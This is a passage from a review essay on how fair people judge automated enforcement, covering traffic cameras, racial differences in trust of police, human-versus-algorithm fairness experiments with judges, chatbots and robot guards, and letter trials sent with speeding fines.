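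Both views that mattered were about the law, not the cameras. For lawfulness, drivers were asked whether the speeding law reflects "the moral values of people like me", which differs considerably from Tankebe's question of whether the police themselves obey the law. The results suggest that drivers who accept the speed limit will mostly keep to it whatever they think of cameras, although they come from a single survey of self-reported behaviour. They are also hard to reconcile with the survey of young drivers, in which neutrality did matter. The difference may be because the young drivers answered questions about particular kinds of camera, or because they differ from a sample whose average age was 49.

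*Speeding and deterrence* (Anderson and Truelove, 2025) compares police officers with camera systems on deterrence. The stronger deterrent need not be the fairer one, because unfair enforcement can still deter people. For example, a driver who hates hidden cameras may slow down because of them.

### Drivers who expect a biased stop

Most of the evidence that people prefer officers to cameras comes from people who expect officers to treat them well. In the United States, that expectation depends heavily on race. *Does Black and Blue Matter?* (Alston and Owens, 2023) cites a Gallup poll taken after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in 2020. In the poll, 56 percent of white respondents but only 18 percent of Black respondents were very confident that their local police would treat them with respect and courtesy.

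Alston and Owens ran an experiment in which people imagined driving through a real but unnamed American city with a 45 mph limit. Participants earned more by going faster but risked a ticket, and the researchers based the odds on the city's ticketing records. Black participants chose to drive at about 46 mph and white participants at 49. Black participants expected a higher chance of a ticket at all but the fastest speeds, but the money at stake couldn't explain the difference in speed. One explanation the researchers give is that Black participants expected an encounter with the police to harm them more in ways other than the fine. The experiment did not involve cameras, but a camera would spare drivers those other harms.

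Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, showed 394 Americans a made-up news story about a city deciding whether to post a police officer or install a red-light camera at a dangerous junction. A randomly chosen half saw the story with a photo of two white officers, and the rest saw it with a photo of two Black officers.

Université Laval's summary of the study, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, reports that 69 percent of Black respondents rated the camera more favourably than the police when the photo showed white officers, compared with 45 percent when it showed Black officers. When asked which they preferred, 59 percent of Black respondents chose the camera in the first case and 43 percent in the second. The photo made no significant difference to white respondents.

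The camera was the same in both stories, so Black respondents' opinion of it depended on which officers it was compared with. Part of the reason seems to be fear of what else might happen at a stop, such as a search, which a red-light camera can't carry out even if it issues an unfair ticket. Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36 percent ranked the likelihood of a search as one of the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16 percent of those who saw Black officers.

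This is stronger evidence about cause than the Australian survey, because the researchers chose the photos at random. It is also rather imprecise, because the study had only 116 Black respondents, who were recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. If they were split evenly between the two photos, the true difference between the groups, measured at 69 and 45 percent, could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

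Reminding people of biased policing can also make cameras more popular with the wider public. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* (Ralph, Barajas and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a representative sample of American adults. Some participants read that cameras could reduce racial bias and contact with the police. Support was 71 percent among those who read this, compared with 57 percent without the message, according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases*. The message did not raise support in every group, but the researchers saw no sign of a backlash. However, the experiment measured support for cameras, and people can support a policy without thinking it would treat them fairly.

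Whether cameras are less biased than police is a separate question, and the answer in Chicago depends on what the ticket numbers are compared with. *Study: Chicago Speed Cameras More Equitable Than Police* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Black and white drivers received camera tickets roughly in proportion to their share of road users, which was not true of police stops. *Support for camera enforcement increases when put in racial justice context* (Streetsblog NYC, 2022) cites a ProPublica investigation that found 38 percent of speed-camera tickets went to majority-Black ZIP codes, which had 27 percent of the city's population. These findings can both be true because the first compares tickets with the people on the road and the second with the people who live in an area.

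The Australian surveys can't show whether the same divide exists there. Truelove and colleagues did not report results by race, and only six of their drivers had been fined by police, too few to compare people by experience. There is also less direct evidence of Black drivers' views than some advocates imply. *Investing in Evidence-Based Alternatives to Policing* (2021), a fact sheet from the Vera Institute, an American group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, describes cameras as popular "especially among Black drivers" but gives no figure.

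Truelove and colleagues argue that police should not cut back their own enforcement because of phone-detection cameras, since drivers value the human contact. The Vera Institute wants cameras and unarmed civilians to replace police in routine traffic enforcement, because drivers get searched, insulted and sometimes killed during police stops. A government that adds cameras and keeps all its traffic stops would follow the Australian researchers' advice, but would do little for drivers who prefer cameras because they fear being pulled over.

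## Is the same decision judged less fair when an algorithm makes it?

A camera differs from a police officer in several ways, including whether anyone talks to the driver and when the driver learns of the fine, so comparing the two doesn't show whether people object to the machine itself. To test that, researchers keep the decision the same and tell some people that a human made it and others that an algorithm did. People usually rate the algorithm's decision as somewhat less fair, a difference called the human–AI fairness gap. The gap is fairly small, and giving specific reasons for the decision or having a human check it can shrink or close the gap. For police decisions, there is sometimes no gap.

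### Changing only the decision-maker

These studies are vignette experiments, in which each participant reads a short story about a decision and then rates the decision. The researchers write several versions that differ in one or two details, such as whether a judge or an algorithm refused bail, and randomly assign one to each participant. If the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the changed detail.

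However, readers have nothing at stake, and they usually rate how someone else was treated. The story leaves out an officer's tone of voice and the fear of a search, or reduces them to a phrase. Readers also learn from the story who made the decision, which a driver in Queensland may not know, and the researchers decide how accurate the algorithm in the story is.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, defend the method by citing tests in which vignettes predicted real behaviour well. Those tests used vignettes that encourage people to compare options. In most of the experiments below, each person read about only one kind of decision-maker, so the tests are limited evidence that these experiments predict real behaviour.

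### Police officers who follow an algorithm

In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) tested how 642 people in the UK judged two police decisions. Some participants read about a sergeant who noticed suspicious men and carried out a stop and search. Others read about an inspector who sent extra officers to a crime hotspot, leaving fewer for other areas. The sergeant or inspector relied on either experience or a new algorithm. The decision then either succeeded or failed. The search either turned up items that could be used in a crime or didn't, and crime in the hotspot either fell by 16 percent or stayed the same.

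Combining these three differences gave eight versions of the story. The experiment compared officers who used their own judgement with officers who followed software. An officer acted in all eight versions, so the experiment did not test a machine acting alone.

Participants rated trust, defined as whether the officer had made a competent and appropriate decision, and fairness, defined as whether the decision was impartial. This is a narrow meaning of fairness, close to neutrality. The scores below are centred on zero, so a negative score is below the experiment's average.

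| What participants rated | Officer's own judgement | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: stop and search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Trust: officers sent to an area | 0.19 | −0.41 |
| Fairness: stop and search | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fairness: officers sent to an area | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The algorithm reduced trust only when the decision was whether to send police to an area, but there the gap was large, at nearly 0.8 standard deviations. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly overall, although the paper's abstract states that people see an algorithm's decision as less fair. The algorithm was rated less fair for sending officers to an area and slightly fairer for stop and search, though the stop and search difference was small enough to be due to chance.

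Surprisingly, people accepted an algorithm for the more personal decision. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public has heard a lot about racial bias in stop and search, so the officer's own judgement may not have seemed an attractive alternative. They also suggest that people may consider a decision about a whole neighbourhood more serious and want a human to make it. Readers may also have given the sergeant some credit for having seen the men himself, even when he used the software.

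Trust depended more on whether the decision worked than on whether an algorithm was involved (a difference of 0.46 against 0.31). Participants also thought a successful decision was less biased than an unsuccessful one, although the officer had known no more when making it. This applied about equally to officers and algorithms. If people judge real enforcement in the same way, a few well-publicised false positives could make a system seem biased as well as inaccurate.

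Americans, by contrast, rated humans and algorithms almost equally fair in a similar police decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 people about procedures for predicting violent crime in different parts of a city. On a scale from 1 to 7, a police officer deciding alone scored 4.51 for fairness and a fully automated system scored 4.50. The same participants rated humans as fairer than machines in decisions about school admissions and about where to settle refugees.

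The machine's score was only slightly lower for policing than for the other two decisions. The human's score was much lower for policing than for a school admissions board (5.15) or an immigration officer (5.00). The gap therefore closed mainly because people thought less of the police. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police brutality, including the murder of George Floyd, may have reduced trust in officers. The alternative to the camera also mattered in the red-light camera experiment.

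### A day in robot court

The clearest evidence of a fairness gap concerns judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments with large samples of Americans. In the first, 1,710 people read about a man called John Smith who wanted a refund for a 2,500-dollar camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. The researchers varied three things:

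- whether a human or an algorithm decided
- whether John had a hearing, which with the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions
- whether anyone could follow the reasoning, because it worked like a flowchart, or whether it was too complex to describe simply

Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than the human's on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points. Both gaps are fairly small, at about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation.

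A hearing and understandable reasoning each raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points in both experiments. In the bail experiment, together they raised it by 0.58 points, equal to the gap between human and AI judges. An AI judge that offered both therefore rated about as well as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Offsetting doesn't help much if the human judge also listens and explains, because the human's rating rises too. An AI compares best with a rushed or inscrutable human, such as an official who decides a case from the file.

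A hearing was worth an estimated 0.47 points before a human and 0.13 before an algorithm in the first experiment, and 0.36 and 0.23 in the second, but the differences between human and algorithm were not significant. People clearly value a hearing before an algorithm, though they may well value it less than one before a human.

To investigate why the gap exists, Chen and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some other belief. If people think an algorithm makes more mistakes, for example, and consider error-prone judges unfair, then beliefs about accuracy explain part of the gap. In the bail experiment, the shares were:

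| Belief about the judge | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|
| How often its decisions are correct | 29.3% |
| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John felt he could voice his arguments | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues find this encouraging for AI judges because a machine can become more accurate, and people can learn that it has, even if it may never understand a defendant as a person does. But participants had read that both the judge and the algorithm predicted risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", so asserting that a system is accurate doesn't remove the doubt.

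Voice explained only a tiny share of the gap because the researchers gave the human and the algorithm hearings equally often, which left little difference in voice between them. Voice still mattered, since a hearing raised ratings by 0.3 points. On a real street, an officer can listen, unlike a camera, so voice could explain much more of any difference.

The analysis also has a statistical weakness, because participants rated the procedure's fairness before they answered the questions about accuracy and thoroughness. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might give it low ratings on everything, and doubts about its accuracy and thoroughness would then wrongly appear to have caused the low fairness rating. Chen and colleagues adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but acknowledge that their method depends on a strong assumption they can't check.

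Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated fully automated decisions as less fair than human ones overall, but did not think they were significantly less accurate. Adjusting for perceived accuracy hardly changed the fairness gap, which casts some doubt on perceived accuracy as the explanation. No human could override the automated system's decisions, and participants may have objected to that. If so, publishing a lower error rate would not be enough to make a fully automated system seem fair.

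### An explanation of one's own case

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of giving reasons more directly than Chen and colleagues, who had told people that a decision was easy to understand without showing them the reasoning. Henning and Langenbach gave 4,250 people in Germany official notices to read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some notices ended with a human signature, while others had no signature and stated that the decision was fully automated.

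Each participant received one of five levels of explanation. In the daycare case, the mother's notice contained:

- no reasons
- a statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria for allocating places
- the criteria, and a statement that she could have got an offer if she had considered centres further from home
- the criteria, and a statement that the centres she had chosen had no free places

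The table shows how fair people thought the decisions were across all three cases, compared with a human decision without reasons. The figures are points on a seven-point scale and come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
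| What caused the result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Giving reasons specific to the person's case improved how people judged both human and automated decisions. The improvement was larger for automated decisions, which cut the gap from about half a point to about 0.2 points. The gap was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases, but it persisted in the daycare case. People also preferred an automated decision with specific reasons to a human decision that only cited the regulations.

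This result is more hopeful than that of the robot-judge experiments, where an understandable decision raised the ratings of humans and machines about equally. Reading an actual explanation may reassure people that a machine has examined the case more than being told that its reasoning resembles a flowchart. The studies also differ in country and in what was at stake, so the difference in results could have other causes.

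Referring to "applicable regulations" also raised ratings, although it gave no information about the case. When a human decided university admissions, it raised ratings as much as specific reasons did. An agency could therefore increase its perceived legitimacy with an uninformative sentence, without increasing its deserved legitimacy.

Henning and Langenbach measured fairness by averaging one question about the decision itself and another about how the authority had treated the applicant. The answers were so closely related that we can learn little from the study about procedural justice separately from the outcome. The study also didn't involve any punishment. An explanation might help a mother without a daycare place by telling her that a centre further away had room. But a driver who was holding a phone already knows how he could have avoided the fine, and a clear photograph gives him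 a specific reason for it. Explanations probably add more where the accusation is harder to check, such as a benefit debt that software has calculated from several years of records.

### A human who checks the machine

Few governments leave the whole decision to software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared four procedures that gave people different amounts of control. In one, a human decided alone. In another, a human always analysed the case as well as consulting the algorithm. A third procedure also left the final say with a human, who usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes did a separate analysis. In the last, the algorithm made a final decision. Their average fairness ratings from 1 to 7 were:

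| Procedure | Predictive policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm, human always analyses | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes analyses | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

People gave the highest ratings to having a human and an algorithm both examine every case, partly because they expected this to be the most accurate method. For policing, they rated it half a point higher than an officer alone. But it saves no work, since a person still has to examine every case. The arrangement that takes less work, in which the human usually relied on the algorithm, was rated about the same overall as a human alone (4.84 against 4.89).

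Every procedure, including full automation, scored above the midpoint of the scale. But the participants came from an online marketplace for small tasks, and nearly 80 percent had a college or professional degree, so other Americans may be less accepting of automation.

Several of the same researchers studied courts again in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with a total of 7,651 participants. People again rated an algorithm as less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary for a seminar on the work, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one,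 and even the brief review closed the gap completely.

A quick human check had a larger effect than a hearing or an understandable decision had in the earlier robot-judge experiments. Those additions made an AI judge seem about as fair only as a human judge who lacked them, whereas the check made the algorithm seem about as fair as an ordinary human judge. The result also suggests that people care more about whether a human is responsible for the decision than about how much work the human does.

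The 2023 study's results differ somewhat, because participants rated the procedure higher when a human analysed every case. The studies' wording may explain the difference. A judge who briefly reviews a recommendation has still looked at it, while the officials in the 2023 study usually skipped their own analysis. People may object less to a short check than to no check at all. Their ratings don't measure whether the check catches errors, and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that token oversight could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

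The human check closed the gap completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the courts that combined a judge with an algorithm as less fair than white participants did. Black liberals may have less faith in American judges, and a human reviewer reassures only people who trust the reviewer. The published summaries of the experiments don't establish whether this explains the difference.

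In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, Black participants rated the procedures as more accurate than other participants did (5.65 against 4.75 out of 7), including when the procedure was fully automated. Black Americans therefore cannot be assumed to be more suspicious of algorithms in general. None of the decisions in that study took place in a court. Together with the red-light camera experiment, these results suggest that the institution using the algorithm matters at least as much as the algorithm.

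The finding about human review is promising for a scheme like Queensland's phone cameras, where several people check a photograph before the state issues a fine. But participants read about the review in the story, and human review can't reassure a driver who doesn't know about it and assumes that software issued his fine.

### From the courtroom to the street

Judges are a high standard to compare a machine with. A street enforcement system usually replaces a police officer or enforces the law where no officer would have been present. The policing results suggest that people may view a machine more favorably when it is compared with an officer than with a judge, particularly if they expect officers to treat them badly.

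The task may matter too. Bail and sentencing require someone to predict what a person will do or judge how much he is to blame, while a speed camera mostly measures. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees considered humans fairer for complex tasks but algorithms fairer for simple ones. In another study they describe, Araujo and colleagues found that people rated humans and algorithms about equally in general, but preferred algorithms when the consequences were severe. Chen and colleagues found neither pattern. In their study, the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions was not significantly smaller for a smudge on a camera lens than for a manslaughter sentence, so people may not accept a machine just because its job is simple.

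A hearing also has a different purpose in court than in a speeding case. John gave his account before the bail decision and could hope to affect it. A speeding driver normally objects after the fine arrives, and under strict liability many true explanations make no difference. The 0.3 points that a hearing added in the robot-judge experiments might therefore overstate what a speeding driver would gain from talking to a machine. A hearing could matter much more for offences that depend on circumstances, such as loitering or causing a disturbance.

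Chen and colleagues worry that people who think robot judges are unfair will be less inclined to obey the law, but their experiments measured opinions and can't show this. Going by the correlations Walters and Bolger found for human authorities, a fairness gap of this size would reduce compliance by only about 0.02 standard deviations, even if the links were entirely causal. The damage could be greater if people dealt with the machine repeatedly, or if its unfairness became a public scandal. The experiments didn't test either possibility, because participants read only one story.

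Human review is also much easier to arrange when the decision can wait. An official can check a traffic photograph days later and discard any mistake by the software before the driver hears about it. A patrol robot that orders someone to leave a station has to act while that person is there. Unless someone is watching and can step in immediately, any review comes after the person has been made to leave.

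## Can a letter or a chatbot treat people fairly?

Drivers caught by a camera are usually first notified by post, so any courtesy or explanation has to be in writing. In Queensland, some speeding drivers received a letter based on procedural justice along with the fine. Those aged 25 and over later committed fewer speeding offences than drivers who got only the fine. Unlike the roadside trials, this one measured what drivers did afterwards, but the letter also contained safety information, which may explain the difference. A chatbot can reply and a letter can't, but people rate a police chatbot as less fair than a human operator who types the same words.

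### A letter with the fine

The Queensland Speeding Engagement Trial covered 16,155 drivers who received camera-detected speeding notices in late August and early September 2017. A control group of 7,946 got only the usual notice, and the other 8,209 also got the letter. The researchers used government records to count each driver's offences in the 12 months before and after. The Queensland Police Service funded the study.

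The researchers borrowed some of the wording from the Brisbane breath-test script and some from a British trial with speeding drivers. They tried to cover the elements of procedural justice as follows:

- trustworthy motives: the letter gave the number of people killed and injured in speed-related crashes in Queensland, and explained how policing helps and how the state spends the fines, for instance on better roads, safety education and blood products
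- neutrality: it explained how the authorities set speed limits to reduce serious collisions
- respect: the researchers relied on these same explanations to convey it
- voice: they added nothing, because a camera notice doesn't allow for a conversation

The passage about spending the fines seems well chosen, since many drivers suspect that cameras exist to raise money. The passage about speed limits is a weaker example of neutrality because it explains why there is a limit, but not how anyone decided that the driver had broken it.

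Drivers could still dispute the fine, as they could with the ordinary notice, but an informal plea would probably achieve little. In *More FAQs on traffic infringement notices*, the Queensland Police Service answers "No" to first-time offenders who ask for leniency, because it considers speeding a danger to life. The trial therefore tested the effect of an explanation while giving drivers hardly any voice.

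Over the next year, drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter had 11 percent fewer speeding offences than those who got only the notice, after adjusting for their earlier offences and other differences. The letter made no significant difference to speeding by younger drivers, or to other traffic offences such as running a red light.

### How far to trust the 11 percent

This result applies only to older drivers. The researchers ran four tests, and each extra test raised the chance of finding a difference by luck. They had reason to look at young drivers separately, because they speed more and seem to respond less to enforcement. But finding a significant effect in older drivers and not in younger ones doesn't establish that the letter worked better on the older ones. The trial may have had too few young drivers to detect a similar effect.

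The researchers also randomised batches of notices rather than individual drivers. If one batch came mostly from the same camera on the same morning, its drivers would tend to resemble each other, and the trial would provide less information than if all 16,155 drivers had been randomised individually. Ignoring this makes a result look more certain than it is, and the researchers don't mention adjusting for it. They did compare each group with its own record from the year before, which helps if one group happened to start with worse drivers.

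The statistical model held constant the number of months before a driver's next offence, which is odd because a letter that works should lengthen that time. Adjusting for part of the outcome can distort the estimate in either direction.

A notice also goes to the vehicle's registered owner, who can transfer the fine to whoever was driving. The researchers couldn't see these transfers, so some of the people they followed may not have been the ones speeding. This would probably make the letter's effect look smaller than it was rather than create a false one.

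If the letter did reduce speeding, it's unclear why. The *Queensland Speeding Engagement Trial* (2017) outlines a plan to test whether the letter improved drivers' views of the police and of speed enforcement, but the published results cover only offences. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether recipients felt more fairly treated, and that drivers may instead have slowed down because they learned about the dangers of speeding.

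If the letter worked because it seemed fair, Tyler's model would predict fewer traffic offences of every kind, not just less speeding, although the others may have been too rare for the trial to detect a small change. A message about the dangers of speeding would mainly reduce speeding, as happened here. The researchers use this pattern to argue against a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave better because they think someone is watching them. That argument isn't very convincing, because a driver who gets an extra letter about speeding may feel watched only for speeding.

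The size of the effect also casts doubt on fairness as the explanation. Going by the correlations Walters and Bolger found, a fairness script would improve compliance by only about 0.014 standard deviations. A trial with 8,000 drivers in each group can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.04 or more, so it would probably have missed the letter's effect if the letter worked only by making enforcement seem fairer. A trial that sent some drivers only the safety facts, and others only the explanation of limits and fines, would help settle the question.

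### A British leaflet and its correction

The British trial that influenced the Queensland letter used the line "No driver means to kill. They were just going too fast". West Midlands Police ran it with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public policy. The police redesigned the penalty notice and added a leaflet. In *How are experiments in the Midlands leading to safer streets?*, Murray (2018), then the force's assistant chief constable, describes a picture of a memorial on a lamp post and figures on how many people speeding drivers had killed. He wrote that more drivers paid, far fewer went to court and fewer reoffended.

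The Behavioural Insights Team's *BIT Update Report 2015-16* (2016) gives early results for 15,346 drivers. Payment rose from 16.1 to 18.3 percent with the new documents, and prosecutions fell from 8 to 4.7 percent.

In July 2021 the Behavioural Insights Team published a correction. A repeat of the trial with London's Metropolitan Police had found no effect, so the analysts went back to the original data. They had not properly accounted for a sudden dip in prosecutions during the trial, and their code contained errors. The new analysis found no significant effect on prosecutions or reoffending. By then, the Queensland researchers had already used the British material in their letter.

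Another repeat, in Sussex, had a better result. According to East Sussex County Council's *Understanding how to reduce crashes and save lives*, drivers received either the old notice or a new one, and either the old leaflet or a new one. The new notice was simpler, and the new leaflet had an emotive headline, a photograph of the site of a fatal crash, and an explanation of why speed limits exist. Drivers who got both new documents were 23 percent less likely to reoffend within six months than those who got both old ones.

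The old Sussex leaflet also covered the dangers of speeding, so telling drivers about them can't alone explain the improvement. The explanation of speed limits might have helped, but so might the photograph or the simpler notice. The council gives no results for drivers who got only one of the new documents, which would have helped show which changes mattered. The Behavioural Insights Team called the Sussex result surprising and didn't know why the approach worked there but not in the West Midlands.

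Sussex Police also wrote to about 55,000 drivers who had committed a speeding offence in the previous three years. The letter arrived just after New Year, with a photo of the driver's car speeding, an explanation of how the authorities set limits and the name of a chief superintendent. Recipients were 8 percent less likely to speed over the next 12 months than drivers who didn't get it. The polite explanation from a named officer may have persuaded them, but the unexpected photo would also have reminded them that the police were watching.

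Savigar-Shaw and Wells, in *Enveloping the research evidence*, review research on warning letters, which British police send to drivers without imposing a penalty. The evidence is mixed. One early study linked the letters to fewer collisions but not fewer convictions, and another found that safety materials had no effect on driving records. A more recent scheme sent over 700,000 letters to keepers of apparently uninsured vehicles, and almost 80 percent reportedly then insured them. However, the review gives no figure for similar people who received no letter, some of whom would have bought insurance anyway.

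Savigar-Shaw and Wells suggest ways to include each element of procedural justice in a letter. To show trustworthy motives, the police can explain why they were looking for the offence and how they checked the evidence. To show respect and neutrality, they can use a respectful tone, describe the offence exactly, and say that everyone caught the same way gets the same outcome. To give drivers a voice, they can include contact details. This is voice only in a loose sense, since the police decide to send the warning before the driver can reply.

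They also warn that accusations and too much fear can make drivers defensive. The Sussex leaflet, which mentions killing, comes close to what they advise against, yet it had one of the better results.

They also suggest that a senior officer sign the letter, to remind the driver that another human knows about his offence. The signature is useful information if an officer has looked at the case. But if software selected the driver and wrote the letter, the signature would increase perceived legitimacy by misleading him.

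### Rule-breakers on social media

Social media platforms also send written notices to people who break rules, often after software has detected the offence. In a study published in 2021, Tyler and colleagues found that users who had posted nudity were less likely to do so again if they felt the platform had treated them fairly.

Removing posts from a platform is closer to camera enforcement than a conversation with a police officer is, and the study measured behaviour rather than opinion. But the sample was small, and users who accept a ban on nudity may both find its enforcement fairer and be less inclined to break it again. A platform could test whether fair treatment itself makes a difference by randomly varying whether users get a specific reason or a chance to appeal, then counting later violations. The result still might not apply to traffic fines, because losing a post matters less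 to most people than a fine, and they can leave a platform they resent.

### The same words from a human and a chatbot

A chatbot can answer questions and ask for someone's side of the story, so in principle it can give people more voice than a letter can. *'To whom am I speaking?'* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judge a chatbot that uses exactly the same words as a human. In the study, 640 people in the UK read an online chat in which a woman called Jane reported either graffiti or a burglary to the police. The operator was either a human called Robin or a chatbot called Bobbybot, and ended the chat by either promising to send an officer as soon as possible or merely recording the report.

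Participants rated the fairness of the process before they learned the outcome. The scores in this table are in standard deviations, with zero as the average.

| What participants rated | Human | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Process: graffiti | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Process: burglary | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Outcome: burglary, officer promised | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Outcome: burglary, report only recorded | −0.37 | −0.65 |

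Participants rated the human as fairer than the chatbot by about 0.3 standard deviations, for both the process and the outcome, which is similar to the gap for robot judges. They also thought the human had explained more clearly what the police would do, although the explanations were identical. But what the police did about a burglary mattered more than whether a human or a chatbot handled the chat. Participants considered the outcome fairer when a chatbot promised to send an officer than when a human only recorded the crime.

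Bradford and colleagues had expected the chatbot to do better on neutrality, but participants were more likely to think that the police had based their decision on the facts when the operator was human. According to the paper's abstract, there were no significant differences in neutrality or in how the operator treated Jane, but the results favour the human on both. People may see a speed camera as more neutral than a chatbot because the camera measures something, while the chatbot has to interpret a story.

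The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers excluded 65 of the 320 people who read a chat with the human. Those 65 thought that Jane was talking to a machine, while nobody made the opposite mistake. If they had rated the process like the chatbot group, including them would have reduced the gap from 0.32 to about 0.26. Their mistake also matters in practice, because a police force gets little benefit from a human operator if the public thinks the operator is a chatbot.

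*What do the public expect from online crime reporting?* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2024) describes a second experiment, in which 648 people read either a polite, respectful chat about a burglary or a less respectful one. Participants noticed the difference whether the operator was human or a chatbot. But politeness and respect substantially affected their satisfaction with the human and had little or no effect on their satisfaction with the chatbot.

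This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make automated enforcement acceptable by making it more polite. One explanation is that people see courtesy from a person as a sign of respect, but assume a chatbot is polite because someone programmed it to be. In their 2025 paper, Bradford and colleagues compare this to research in which people preferred artworks they believed a human had made, even when the works were the same.

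The researchers recommend chatbots for less serious crimes and humans for serious or sensitive ones. Their first experiment gives only weak support for this division. The human's advantage in process fairness was 0.39 for the burglary and 0.25 for the graffiti, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the graffiti report more favourably whether a human or a chatbot handled it.

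Courteous writing may help even when people don't see it as a machine's own behaviour. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *When trust turns digital*, asked 638 people in the UK to report an imaginary crime online. Most thought the experience was fair and efficient. A follow-up email designed to convey procedural justice increased support for online reporting. A prompt meant to evoke trust in the police also increased support, and it improved people's ratings of the experience.

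### Victims and suspects

The chat and online-reporting experiments all concern people who report crimes, not people the police accuse. Jane wanted help, ideally a visit from an officer, whereas a driver facing a fine wants the police to drop it. He may care less about warmth and more about whether his explanation can change the decision. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

Giving people a voice also takes more than a text box. Andrews, Clayton and colleagues studied the people responsible for moving police contact online in England and Wales. The title of their paper, *Free text is essentially the enemy of what we're trying to achieve*, suggests that a system built for efficiency may leave little room for people to explain themselves in their own words. Fixed categories are easier to process, but a driver with an unusual emergency may not find one that fits.

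A chatbot could ask for that reason before anyone issues a fine, which neither a camera nor a letter enclosed with the fine can do. But a suspect takes a risk by answering. If he explains that he was speeding because his child was ill, he also admits that he was driving and speeding. To treat him fairly, the police would have to tell him before he types anything whether they can use his answer against him.

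## Do people obey robots, and what happened when police used them?

Unlike a letter or a chatbot, a robot can stand in someone's way and tell them to leave. In experiments, many people obeyed robots, though fewer than obeyed a human giving the same orders. Some obeyed for reasons that had little to do with whether the robot had any right to command them. Police have so far given patrol robots very little power. In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, robots remind riders to wear helmets. Their maker reports that offences have fallen sharply, but nobody else has confirmed this. In the United States, most of the known security robot programmes have ended. Where the reasons are known, poor results were a reason at least as often as public opposition.

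### A robot at the door

Four experiments with American participants tested how people judge a guard who checks visitors at an office building. In the first, 99 people looked at pictures of a muscular metal robot speaking to someone at the entrance. They rated how fair, friendly and intimidating it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The robot averaged 3.20 for fairness when polite and 2.41 when rude.

The researchers then asked another 118 people to rate how polite several ways of asking to look in a bag were. In the third experiment, 101 people saw either the robot or a human guard make four of these requests. The table shows the average ratings. The fairness ratings combine the robot and the human guard.

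| What the guard said | Politeness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 4.62 | 3.80 |
| "Stop. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 2.52 | 2.74 |
| "Hello. Give me your bag for inspection." | 2.16 | 3.05 |
| "Stop! Give me your bag for inspection." | 1.17 | 2.07 |

A blunt order that began with "Hello" seemed fairer than a courteous request that began with "Stop", even though people had rated the order slightly less polite. Perhaps "Stop" suggests that the guard already suspects the visitor of something.

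The fourth experiment replaced the pictures with 12-second animations, which 213 people watched. The polite guard scored 4.17 for fairness and the rude one 2.31. In the two experiments that included a human guard, people's ratings of the robot and the human did not differ significantly.

This seems to contradict the British experiment, in which courtesy improved people's satisfaction with a human police operator but had little effect on their satisfaction with a chatbot. Part of the difference may be that each participant saw the guard be polite in some scenes and rude in others, which made the wording the obvious thing to judge. People may also worry more about rough treatment when they are stopped at a door than when they are reporting a burglary.

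The evidence for no difference between robot and human guards is weaker than the evidence for an effect of politeness. Each participant saw only one kind of guard, so the third experiment had roughly 50 people per group. With groups that small, it would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about what the chatbot study found, around two times in three. The fourth experiment would miss it about four times in ten. So people may well see robot guards as slightly less fair than human ones.

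The participants were also onlookers. They judged how a guard treated somebody else, and nobody asked to see their own bags.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

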